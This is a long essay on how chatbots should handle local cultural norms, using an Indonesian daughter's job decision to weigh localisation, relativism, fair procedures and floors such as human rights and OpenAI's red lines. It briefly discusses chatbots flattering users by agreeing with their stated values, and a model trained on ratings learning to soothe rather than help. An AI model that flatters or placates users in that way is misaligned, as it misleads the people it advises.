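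A developer should therefore decide norm by norm rather than adopt a whole national profile. The daughter's question involves deference to parents, a subject on which knowing her country is more informative than it is on most others. But a society's general level of conformity is a poor guide to particular cases. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that bore on specific situations. Across the four Asian communities, conformity received more weight than self-direction on questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). The job offer could count as a life choice or as a family matter, and the developer's choice of category would partly determine the answer.

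### Other units a developer could use

Taras and colleagues tested several alternatives to country as a guide to people's values. Occupation did best among the personal characteristics. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in attitudes to unequal power, but only 12.8 per cent of the variance in competitiveness, compared with 18.5 per cent for country. Age and gender explained very little. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

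But nobody proposes a chatbot with the values of lawyers, with good reason. The two lawyers may give similar answers without expecting anything of each other, as members of a community do, and they share no institution that could settle a dispute about what lawyers value. So a model may have no reason to follow the norms of the group that best predicts people's values. All the units below except the individual have a better claim to be communities, but each unit suits different questions.

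| Unit | What it is useful for | Whom it tends to misfit | How a chatbot could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Law, schools, public services | Minorities on any disputed norm | Location or account settings, though travellers confuse both |
| Language | Tone, idiom, forms of address | Speakers in other countries, and people who write in a second language | The user's message |
| Faith | Worship, diet, rules of marriage | Lapsed members, reformers and rival schools | Only if the user mentions it |
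| Region | Local customs and dialect | Newcomers, and either city or countryside | Location, roughly |
| Ethnic group | Kinship, ceremonies, inheritance | Mixed families and people who do not identify with the group | Only if the user mentions it, since names mislead |
| Diaspora | Expectations that cross borders | People who emigrated to escape those expectations | Only if the user mentions it |
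| Individual user | The user's own aims | Other people whom the advice affects | What the user says, or answers to questions |

Some national borders have matched communities poorly since they were drawn. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. A model localised for Nigeria would have to cover many peoples, including the Igbo, whose customs the models handled poorly in the test described earlier. The developer might localise by language instead, but several communities can share one. People may also write to a chatbot in a language other than their community's, as many Indonesians who speak Javanese or Sundanese at home will do by writing in Indonesian.

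Dividing a country into regions or ethnic groups helps less than one might expect. Taras and colleagues point out that smaller regions may be more uniform internally but will often resemble one another, so the developer gets more profiles but little more information. Someone also has to choose the divisions. Yao and colleagues divided China into five regions and Singapore by ethnicity. In Japan and South Korea, they mainly separated the big metropolitan areas from the rest of the country, as the local firms that recruited the participants had suggested. These choices are reasonable, but a recruiter who thought religion or class more important would have produced a different picture of which Japanese and Koreans disagree.

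A single cultural label is not enough for people in a diaspora. A woman in Rotterdam with Indonesian parents lives under Dutch law, may write in Dutch, and has to deal with an aunt in Surabaya. If she is offered a job and asks about the contract, the country she lives in matters. If she asks how her aunt will take the news, her family's customs matter. If she asks whether to accept the job, neither Indonesians nor Dutch people in general have special authority. It seems better to let the question determine which community counts, if any, than to assign each user to a culture and answer everything from there.

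### Community as a starting guess

Reflecting each user's own values seems most accurate, but a chatbot usually knows very little about the person writing to it. Yao and colleagues note that personalisation needs extensive data about each user and works badly for new ones. They also argue that individual preferences cannot settle how to behave towards other people, because that depends on shared roles and expectations. They propose treating information about a community as "an informative, revisable prior" that should not override the values a user has expressed.

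A prior is an estimate made before seeing the evidence. In country A, where 70 per cent approve of young women moving away for work, the prior odds that a new user approves are 7 to 3. Suppose she then makes a remark that people who disapprove are four times as likely to make. The odds become 7 to 12, and the chance that she approves falls to 37 per cent. In country B, where 40 per cent approve, the same remark lowers the chance to 14 per cent. If people who disapprove were 50 times as likely to make the remark, the chances would be about 4 per cent in A and 1 per cent in B, and her country would hardly affect the estimate.

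The proposal goes further than this arithmetic by giving the user's stated values priority, however unusual they are. This seems right for decisions about the user's own life. When the daughter says she wants the job, she is stating a wish about her own life as well as giving the chatbot evidence of her opinions, and it would be strange to weigh that wish against a survey of other people in her country.

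The developer still has to decide what counts as stating one's values. A short questionnaire on a settings page would be easy to build, but the evidence suggests it would not work well. Yao and colleagues used participants' questionnaire answers to predict which of two values each participant would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. What the user says about the case at hand is a much better basis than a stored profile. If she has said nothing relevant and the answer depends on her values, the model can ask her.

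However, most people will not volunteer their values or want to answer questions before every reply. The model's starting guess will therefore shape a large share of ordinary conversations, even if every user can correct it. The proposal makes a bad guess less harmful, but it is still necessary to choose a good one.

### The objection that localisation turns culture into stereotype

Some critics would object even to a revisable guess. To localise a model, a developer has to reduce a community to something that can be written down or trained on, which is likely to capture only the community's most visible norms. The model then presents these norms to millions of people as what Indonesians or Igbo people value. Young people may take this as an authoritative account of their own culture, and parents may quote it to them.

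Re3Culture gives this worry some support. Participants said both what they thought was right and what they believed their community expected, and the two answers differed. The researchers also had language models answer as members of each community. The models' answers varied less between demographic profiles than real people's did. In nearly all the communities, they were closer to what participants believed their community expected than to what participants personally thought. They also matched adults under 45 better than older people and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Developers who use a model to generate cultural training data, as some do, risk training the next model on a narrower range of views than the community holds.

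A model that isn't localised also applies one group's norms to everyone, and in the example of countries A and B, those norms fit fewer people. The developer can limit the harm by collecting people's own views separately from their beliefs about what others expect, and using the two for different purposes. If the daughter asks how her aunt will react, the expected norm is useful even if many people privately reject it, but it is only one consideration if she asks what she should do. The model can also tell her that many families would expect her to consult an older relative first, which she can check against her own family. Saying that Indonesians value this would leave much less room for Indonesians who disagree.

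### The objection that deferring to users removes shared norms

The opposite complaint is that a model which defers to each user no longer follows local norms. Norms about family duty are useful partly because they bind people who would rather be free of them. If the daughter's chatbot starts from her values and her father's starts from his, hers may advise her to go while his advises him to forbid it, and each will return to the argument more certain. Users can also get the model to agree with them by describing their wishes as their values. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has little reason to resist this, so deference can easily turn into flattery.

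A user's values should affect the aims of the advice but not the facts or the likely consequences. Suppose the daughter says she cares most about staying close to her parents, but plans to leave without telling them. A model that takes her values seriously should tell her that the plan will probably defeat her own purpose, even though this is unflattering. It can also describe what her parents are likely to expect and why, since she will still have to deal with the shared norm.

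This reply depends on the developer training the model on people's stated values rather than on their approval of its answers. The two are easy to confuse because models are usually trained on ratings. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another in PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Although they looked only at conversations about values or controversial subjects, just 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on such ratings learns what people like in an answer, which may include being told that they are right.

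The father is a harder case because a model that adopts his stated value, that a daughter should obey her parents, helps him run someone else's life. The sensible limit is to let users' values override the community's only for the users' own decisions. That protects the daughter if the decision about the job is hers alone, but many parents would say it belongs to the family, and a developer must decide whether they are right before applying the limit.

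## Reasons for a model to follow local norms

If a developer sides with the father because most families around him would, it needs a reason for giving local opinion so much weight. People usually offer one of four reasons, and each justifies a different amount of localisation.

### Advice has to work where the user lives

The least controversial argument is about usefulness:

1. A chatbot that gives advice should help users achieve their aims.
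2. Whether the advice works often depends on how other people react.
3. Those reactions depend on local norms.
4. Therefore, a chatbot should take local norms into account when it gives advice.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) support the third premise in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that people live together despite their disagreements partly because they share a sense of what is appropriate, which prevents some conflicts and settles others. This sense varies with culture and role and is often arbitrary. The arbitrariness strengthens the argument, because even a very capable model can't derive an arbitrary rule from general principles and has to learn it from the people who follow it.

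The argument from usefulness seems sound, but it gives developers a reason only to teach a model local norms, not to make it endorse them. To help the daughter if she wants both the job and a peaceful household, the model should know that announcing her decision at dinner may go badly and that an aunt could raise the subject first. It can use this knowledge without treating the norm as right, just as a travel writer can advise tourists to cover their shoulders in a temple without taking a view on the religion. The same premises would also justify helping the daughter get round the norm if that was her aim.

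The argument is also weaker for families than for strangers. Leibo and colleagues point out that strangers follow general norms that no individual can change alone, whereas how family members treat each other depends on their shared history. Knowing what Indonesians generally expect is probably more useful to someone meeting a new client in Jakarta than to a daughter who has lived with her father all her life.

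### A few companies setting everyone's manners

Another argument starts from the power of the companies. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, an opinion piece, complain that a small number of Western developers decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada, Amharic and Icelandic. Their complaint suggests an argument of this form:

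1. A few companies choose the default values of chatbots that people use all over the world.
2. Most of those people never agreed to these values and cannot easily avoid them.
3. It is wrong to impose values on people who have not agreed to them and cannot easily avoid them.
4. Therefore, the companies should follow the norms of the people they serve.

The second premise is true of some users and not others. An adult who picks one chatbot from several, and can tell it to answer differently, has a fairly easy way out, but a pupil whose school has adopted a chatbot does not. Neither do the users Barkin worries about, who don't notice the foreign assumptions behind fluent Indonesian.

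More seriously, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Localising by country still leaves some people with a default they reject, as it did in countries A and B. Those people never agreed to their neighbours' values either, so localisation replaces one imposition with another, perhaps smaller one, and the third premise applies to both. The premises instead support making the defaults lean less, disclosing how they lean and letting users change them.

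The argument applies to domestic companies as well as foreign ones. A firm in Jakarta that wrote its founders' views on marriage into a popular chatbot would be doing the same wrong. Someone who objects to the values because they come from abroad needs a different argument.

### The right of a community to decide for itself

Mukherjee and Mathew supply one with their idea of "semantic sovereignty", the right of a community to have its language, culture and values represented accurately and fairly online. They draw on principles of ownership and control that First Nations in Canada established, and they want native speakers and cultural experts to write model constitutions. The argument from collective self-determination runs roughly as follows:

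1. A people has the right to decide the rules of its common life.
2. A chatbot that advises millions of its members about family, school and religion helps to shape those rules.
3. Therefore, the people has the right to decide how the chatbot behaves among them.

This would explain why foreign control is objectionable even when the foreigners choose well, but the second premise only weakly supports the conclusion. Novels, television and relatives also shape family life, and few people think a community may vote on what they say. A defender could reply that a chatbot is different because one company can change its advice to millions of households overnight. This difference is real but one of degree, and it may justify public control over a tutor in state schools more easily than over an app that adults choose for themselves.

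Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that the community has a right to decide, not that developers have a duty to copy prevailing norms. Most people in country A approve of young women moving away for work, but that approval is not a decision about chatbots. They might prefer a chatbot that is more cautious than they are, or one that avoids the subject.

Law is the clearest case of a community deciding its own norms. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to comply with legal rules as if the systems were human actors, because law in a democracy ideally comes from public and accountable institutions. However, they describe this as only a lower bound, and the law rarely covers questions such as whether an adult daughter should consult her uncle before taking a job. So on most questions of manners, nobody has yet exercised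 the community's right to decide. Someone would have to do so on its behalf, and whether a government may do that for its citizens is a separate dispute. Mukherjee and Mathew's cultural experts face the same difficulty, since Kannada speakers disagree about caste and somebody has to choose the experts.

### Keeping ways of life going

The fourth argument looks at what might disappear:

1. A way of life can be valuable to the people who share it.
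2. Chatbots that make the same assumptions everywhere will gradually wear such ways of life away.
3. Developers should avoid destroying something valuable if they can do so at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, developers should make their models follow local norms.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes one way the second premise could come true. He uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested, local meaning into a fixed technical category that seems neutral and is hard to challenge. The chatbots that treated *malu* as a private emotion seem to fit this description. If enough Indonesians learned to talk about *malu* that way, the older meaning might fade. But this is a prediction about slow social change, and chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years.

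Localisation can also oversimplify meanings. In one of Mushkani's cases, participants in a two-year project produced 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn them into preferences for training an image generator. Evaluators favoured the retrained generator's images more often than the original's, but many of their comparisons were neutral. Mushkani suggests that some neutral answers may reflect ambiguity or disagreement, which a choice between two images hides. Similarly, a developer that trained a model on one approved account of *malu* might preserve the word but leave out Indonesians' disagreement about what it means.

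Mushkani accepts that all AI systems simplify. He thinks this is tolerable if the developer limits the system's scope, records its reasons and any dissent, and lets the people affected demand changes. These conditions are sensible, but they make localisation a continuing process rather than a single round of training.

The conclusion is also open to objection, because ways of life are valuable largely for what they do for the people in them. Preserving one is therefore a poor reason to advise the daughter to turn down a job she wants. Family customs have always changed partly because people like her departed from them. The argument shows that a model should be able to explain an Indonesian idea as Indonesians understand it, but it gives much weaker support for telling Indonesians to live by that idea.

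### Why relativism doesn't settle the matter

Some people would think all this unnecessary. Since cultures disagree about right and wrong, they would say, each culture's morality is right for its own members and outsiders have no business interfering. If that were correct, a developer should simply defer to local norms. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Different cultures hold different moral views.
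2. Therefore, "right" can only mean "right for a particular culture".
3. Therefore, it is wrong for people from one culture to interfere with the values of another.

Moral disagreement alone doesn't show that relativism is true. People have disagreed for centuries about the causes of disease, and some of them were mistaken. Morality may be different from medicine in this respect, but a relativist would have to show that.

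The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised the move to the third step in *Morality* (1972). "Wrong" in that step is meant to apply to everyone, including outsiders whose own culture tells them to interfere, but according to the second step, nothing is wrong in that sense. Suppose a developer comes from a culture that regards spreading individual freedom as a duty. By the second step, exporting that culture's values is right for the developer, and the relativist has no grounds for objecting. Williams thought the basic confusion was to derive a non-relative rule about how one society should treat another from the mere fact that societies have different values.

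A relativist could claim only that tolerance is right for *our* culture. This is consistent, but it gives people whose culture doesn't already value tolerance no reason to practise it. A developer in San Francisco probably does value tolerance, but would have to weigh it against its other values, including the daughter's freedom, so it wouldn't automatically defer to local norms.

Williams also doubted that people could or should suspend their moral reactions when they encounter another culture. His example was the horror that Cortés's soldiers felt at Aztec human sacrifice. The soldiers were not especially moral men, but Williams thought it absurd to dismiss their reaction as parochial, because it showed that they saw the victims as human beings.

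He later found some truth in relativism. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that moral judgement of an outlook loses much of its point when the outlook is so distant that nobody could now adopt it, as with a Bronze Age chief's. That doesn't apply to the daughter and her father, because people in the same house could adopt either outlook, and the chatbot's advice may affect which one prevails.

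A developer can reject relativism and still defer to local norms, because its own views may be mistaken, because it respects the people who hold those norms, or because interference causes conflict. These reasons apply in every culture, and they can also explain why a developer should not defer to norms that fall below a minimum standard.

### Principles that people could share

The four arguments give developers reasons to care about local norms, but they don't determine whose version developers should follow when Indonesians disagree. Political philosophers have long asked a similar question about the state.

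Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if they found it, they could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so they would be imposing it. He proposes that they look for a fair way to choose principles for people who hold different but reasonable beliefs. He considers three: finding principles that people already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and using democratic procedures such as voting.

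The first of these comes from John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. People agree on principles for a particular purpose without having to share the same religious or philosophical reasons for them. A devout grandmother and a secular student might both accept that a chatbot must not help a parent lock up an adult child. Her reason might be that her faith demands mercy, and his that he believes in personal freedom.

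Gabriel thinks human rights are the most promising candidate for a worldwide consensus of this kind. He gives three reasons for looking beyond each country's own principles of justice: some societies widely support oppressive practices, countries with decent but different principles can still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide by territory. The last reason looks weaker now that developers can change a model's instructions for each country, but the other two still hold.

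An overlapping consensus may be too general to guide a model. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Nearly everyone in the daughter's town might agree that a chatbot should respect both families and personal freedom, but they would still disagree about the job. Rawls developed the idea to find principles for governing a society's main institutions, not to settle how people should speak to their parents.

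Rawls's readers also disagree about whether companies count among those institutions. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, while others include any that affect people's lives deeply enough. A chatbot that millions consult about their families might qualify on the second reading.

In Rawls's other device, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Those who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, mainly because they thought more about fairness. This is encouraging for questions about who should benefit from AI, and in the daughter's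 case it suggests protecting whoever has most to lose. But the veil can't help much with manners, because someone who doesn't know their own beliefs has no reason to prefer plain speaking to patience.

### Agreement among everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a more demanding test in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), under which a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Everyone must be free to speak, and only the better argument should count, so the father could not win merely because he is the father.

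Some fathers would say that Habermas's test assumes its own conclusion, because a discussion in which a daughter contradicts her father on equal terms already breaks the norm under discussion. Habermas could reply that a norm doesn't bind people if it survives only because they aren't allowed to question it. This reply is strong, but it shows that his procedure is not neutral between the two sides.

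No actual discussion can include everyone a chatbot affects, so somebody must estimate what they could agree to. In a later paper, *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo and others doubt that even ideal discussion would bring rational people to a single ethics. Habermas partly answers this doubt by distinguishing moral questions, which need an answer everyone could accept, from questions about how a particular person or community wants to live, which may have different answers for different people. Advice about a job mostly concerns the second kind of question, unless someone is threatening the daughter.

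### Fair treatment of people's claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that a model should follow principles produced by fair processes. Developers often say that a model should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that neither target gives a model enough guidance when several parties are involved. More importantly, they argue, neither properly accounts for the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people affected.

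Developers who only have to make a chatbot helpful to its users owe nothing to the daughter's father, who isn't using it. But if they must justify its behaviour to everyone it affects, he presumably has a claim to have his views considered too, though not necessarily followed.

The two claims need not be equal. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that responds to Gabriel's earlier work, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The speaker concludes that some algorithmic decisions should include an element of chance. A weighted lottery could be fair when two people want the last place on a course, since it gives both a chance, but it is a bad way to choose family advice. The idea of unequal strength is more useful here, because the daughter's claim to decide about her own work looks stronger than her father's.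 However, he may well deny this, and the original disagreement then becomes one about how to weigh the claims.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, set a standard that is easier to meet. They note that people generally have good reason to accept controversial decisions by unelected public health officials and car designers, because these decision-makers work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others can challenge. They argue that training on human feedback, crowdsourcing values and writing a model constitution all fail to make a model's controversial answers legitimate.

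Their test is probably the most practical for a developer, because it doesn't require fathers and daughters to agree. The well-read employee in San Francisco who rewrote the Indonesian default would fail it if Indonesians could neither oversee nor challenge the decision, however good the new advice was.

### What a fair procedure leaves unsolved

Suppose Indonesians agreed, by a procedure everyone thought fair, that a chatbot should help families reach decisions all their members can live with. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the model could still be misaligned.

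He borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not do what the principal wants, and uses it to identify three problems with AI. The training objective may be a poor substitute for the real one. People may lack the information to check what the system is doing. The system may also serve some people's interests at the expense of others'. A fair procedure mainly addresses the third problem.

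In the Indonesian example, the developer would still have to turn the agreed principle into training data. If annotators rated soothing answers highly, the model might learn to calm people down without helping them decide anything. This could happen even if nobody had cheated in the original procedure. Families might not notice the pattern because they would see only their own conversations.

The principle would also need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. Someone or something must then decide, and the result may become visible only when the model answers real users. Razeghi adds that an audit based on a fixed collection of answers can miss failures if the model answers differently in use. The people who approved a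 constitution's wording would therefore also need to see how the model applies it.

LaCroix is right that fair procedure isn't sufficient, but this doesn't decisively refute Gabriel and Keeling. They propose fair processes as a way to choose the target for alignment, and a model can still miss a well-chosen target. LaCroix also claims that, for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle, which seems too strong. A group of Indonesians could read 200 of the chatbot's answers and judge how many fit the principle they had agreed to. The measure would be rough, and they might disagree about some answers, but it would be better than nothing.

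### Being legitimate and seeming legitimate

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense from philosophers, who ask whether people have good reason to accept a chatbot's rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that others are exercising it rightfully. By this definition, whether a chatbot's rules are legitimate depends on what people think of them.

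Users' trust doesn't depend only on how fairly the rules were made. A company could win most users' trust by hiring a popular cleric to present its Indonesian rules, even if it had written every rule itself and nobody could overturn one. A scrupulously fair panel might fail to win any trust because of a rumour that foreigners were paying it. Many chatbot users also don't know that anyone has chosen a default, so they have no belief about the choice, and a developer shouldn't count their silence as acceptance.

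Public belief in a developer's right to set the rules still matters in practice. Abiri argues that social media companies gave people far greater access to information and to an audience, but faced a crisis because the public questioned their right to set the rules. A developer with an excellent procedure that nobody trusts may meet the same resistance.

Abiri recommends making AI rules in institutions that people already regard as authoritative, explaining them in locally familiar forms and guaranteeing an impartial review of disputed decisions. Impartial review would help make the rules legitimate in both senses. Familiar explanations are riskier, because a company can use them to make a decision look local when it isn't. He accepts that good procedure inside a company can't replace public authorship of the rules.

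He takes his definition from the political theorist David Beetham, whose test was stricter. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham held that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply if they believe it is legitimate. A survey could measure how much Indonesian users trust a chatbot's family advice, but to learn whether that trust was justified, a researcher would have to find out who wrote the chatbot's rules, what reasons they gave and whether any Indonesian had ever changed one.

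## What local norms should not override

Even a fair and trusted procedure can produce rules that harm people like the daughter. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) points out that strong popular support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) adds that if the people negotiating a model's values hold harmful views, the negotiation may endorse those views.

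Some harmful norms are widespread. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In some countries most people hold this view, so a model that followed local opinion would recommend hitting children there. A developer that wants to prevent this needs a minimum standard that local norms cannot override, and there are at least three serious candidates.

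### Three proposed floors

International human rights are the limits on local norms with the widest formal acceptance. The Universal Declaration of 1948 and the treaties that followed prohibit torture and slavery, and guarantee free consent to marriage, freedom of belief and equality before the law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) lets governments restrict some rights, including free expression, but only through laws that are necessary for a listed purpose such as public order or morals. It allows no exceptions to its ban on torture. These treaties bind states rather than companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which are not legally binding, call on companies to respect the same rights everywhere and to look for ways to honour them when local law conflicts.

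Under this minimum standard, a chatbot must not help a father lock up his daughter or force her to marry. It can still use almost any tone and give most family advice, because a father who only begs his daughter to stay violates nobody's rights.

The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) apply to every deployment of the company's own models, including those it adapts for governments. They forbid anyone to use the models to facilitate severe harms, such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. They also forbid using the models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes, and they commit OpenAI to safeguarding privacy.

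Under a further rule from February 2026, localisation of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI promises that each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The company also promises to identify anything it adds and to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

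A business or ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models doesn't have to follow these further rules, although OpenAI encourages it to. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. Such a chatbot could therefore take the father's side in every family dispute without crossing a red line, provided it kept to the company's usage policies.

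OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives less detailed guidance on style, so that the model's manner can vary with language, culture and the individual, and adds guidance on following relevant social norms. The guidance on objectivity remains firmer. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks a person wants to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the red lines unchanged, but noticed more emphasis on using the hardest rules to stop the model from violating applicable laws. That could weaken the protection those rules provide where the law itself is the problem, because a government can change the law.

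Kazeev and Phan propose a floor based on the quality of the answer. They borrow its structure from constrained optimisation, in which one quantity is made as large as possible within fixed limits:

choose the answer a with the highest C(a), among answers that are accurate, honest and lawful

Here C(a) is competence, or how well the answer solves the user's actual problem. A refusal always satisfies the constraints but scores badly on competence, so the model should refuse only when no other answer satisfies the constraints.

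Suppose an honest description of a medical treatment persuades 60 patients in 100 to finish it, and an exaggerated one persuades 75. If honesty were weighed against competence, the model would exaggerate whenever 15 extra patients outweighed the lie. Because honesty is a constraint, no number of extra patients justifies exaggerating. The model may still choose what to emphasise and in what order to present information, as an honest doctor would.

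Evaluators would test each part of this floor separately, checking accuracy against reality, competence against results, and honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true. Lawfulness means that rules apply predictably and to everyone; it does not commit the model to every existing statute. Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan let local norms determine surface matters such as politeness, and they let recommendations vary on genuine disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism, but they do not let local opinion make bribery acceptable advice.

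The three floors overlap less than one might expect. The OpenAI column below lists only the company's red lines, and its other rules may forbid more.

| Request | Human rights | OpenAI's red lines | Kazeev and Phan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to smack a child, where this is legal | Forbidden, on the reading of the UN's child-rights committee | Cover child abuse but do not mention smacking | Forbidden if evidence shows that it harms children |
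| Advice that wives should obey their husbands | Conflicts with equality in marriage | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| A fake customer review | Usually no rule | Forbidden only as part of targeted or large-scale manipulation | Forbidden |
| Help with mass surveillance that local law permits | Forbidden unless necessary and proportionate | Forbidden | Left to separate safety rules |

The "unclear" entry marks a serious gap in Kazeev and Phan's floor. They want the floor to stop models from endorsing domestic violence and caste segregation. But they also count a value as a legitimate local preference if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and both sides are compatible with accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. They concede that gender roles have no external benchmark, so by this test a wife's obedience looks like a legitimate preference. They could cite evidence that unequal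 marriages make women worse off, but a husband who valued order above his wife's independence could accept the evidence and keep his view. Many oppressive norms don't depend on a false claim or a crime, and the floor works best against norms that do.

### Minorities inside minorities

When a developer defers to a community, the people who speak for it may be the ones its weaker members need protection from. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that special rights for minority cultures often strengthen the men who control those cultures, because so many cultural rules concern marriage, sex and the home. She particularly wanted young women to take part in negotiating such rights, since older women often help to enforce the rules.

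Critics, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, objected that Okin took a Western view of other women's religions and underrated the possibility of reform from within. The criticism is fair and suggests that a chatbot should explain the disagreements within a tradition instead of asking women to choose between tradition and freedom.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished *external protections*, which shield a group from decisions made by the larger society, from *internal restrictions*, which limit its members' freedom to question and revise its customs. He thought liberals should accept some external protections but reject internal restrictions. For example, a community seeks an external protection if it asks a developer to stop treating *malu* as a private emotion, but an internal restriction if it asks the developer to stop mentioning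 that some daughters move away against their parents' wishes.

A developer might correct an American bias by adding thousands of respectful examples of families making decisions together, but the model might then stop suggesting that a daughter could decide alone. Okin pointed out that much of the control over women happens at home, so it doesn't appear in any formal rule. A developer therefore has to test what the model tells the daughter, as well as check what the community requested.

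In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed that a cultural group and the state divide authority over a dispute, and that members be able to turn to the other authority if the first fails them. Her aim was to avoid making women choose between their culture and their rights. Suppose a devout woman asks a localised chatbot how to divorce. Her religion may determine whether she can remarry within it, while state law determines who gets the house and what her husband must pay. A good answer would cover both. A model that followed only her community's norms might not mention the house, and one that ignored those norms might leave her legally divorced but unable to remarry in her faith. The chatbot has no authority to divide, so it can only tell her which authorities exist and how to reach them.

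A young man who no longer believes in his family's religion might ask a model whether he should keep attending prayers with them. If the model follows majority opinion, it will urge him to return to the faith. If it assumes a tolerant society, it may encourage him to announce his disbelief, and he could then lose his home or, in some countries, be prosecuted. Kazeev and Phan note that majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support religious penalties that include death for apostasy. The model should use what it knows about these attitudes to warn him of the danger, without treating them as a reason for him to believe.

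Suppose a gay man asks a model whether something is wrong with him. Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex activity, and that well over two billion adults live in populations where most people reject homosexuality. Their floor forbids a model to tell him that he is ill, because that is a medical claim, and the World Health Organization stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1990. But it doesn't clearly forbid telling him that he is sinful, because medical evidence can't refute that. Human rights give him more protection, because the UN's Human Rights Committee found in 1994 that laws against private homosexual acts violate the right to privacy.

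OpenAI's rules also give him some protection beyond the red lines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes a rule from the February 2025 Model Spec against demeaning people for their religion, gender or sexual orientation. The case is harder if he is 15. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe guidance for the model to encourage teenagers at risk to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults. That is usually good advice, but it could be dangerous for a boy whose parents are the risk, so the model would have to detect such cases and suggest someone else.

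### How to address an elder

Forms of address seem the easiest thing to localise. Indonesians commonly address an older man as *Bapak*, literally "father", and a chatbot that used *kamu*, an informal word for "you", might offend him. Following the custom doesn't change the facts or recommendations the chatbot gives. Kazeev and Phan treat such conventions as surface matters, and the other two floors also permit them.

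Manners can express a view about rank. Javanese has several speech levels, and speakers choose between them partly by comparing their status with the other person's. From 1917, a movement in Surabaya called Djawa Dipa campaigned for everyone to use the lowest level, because it regarded the higher ones as a source of inequality. A chatbot that writes Javanese has to use some level, so it can't be completely neutral on this question. But the stakes are low and the user can easily ask for a different level, so a developer can reasonably follow the custom. The same reasoning would not justify a model that addressed husbands as superiors and their wives as juniors.

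### What adult children owe their parents

Advice on duties to parents mostly involves contested values. Kazeev and Phan call it incompetent to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age, or to give individualist career advice to someone who doesn't share its assumptions. They would judge advice by how well it serves the user's goal, and they treat disputes over the goal itself as legitimate disagreement. This doesn't settle whether the decision is the daughter's alone.

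Some of the relevant questions are factual. For example, whether a Singaporean must support her father is a legal question as well as a moral one, because Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act lets parents aged 60 or over who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their adult children.

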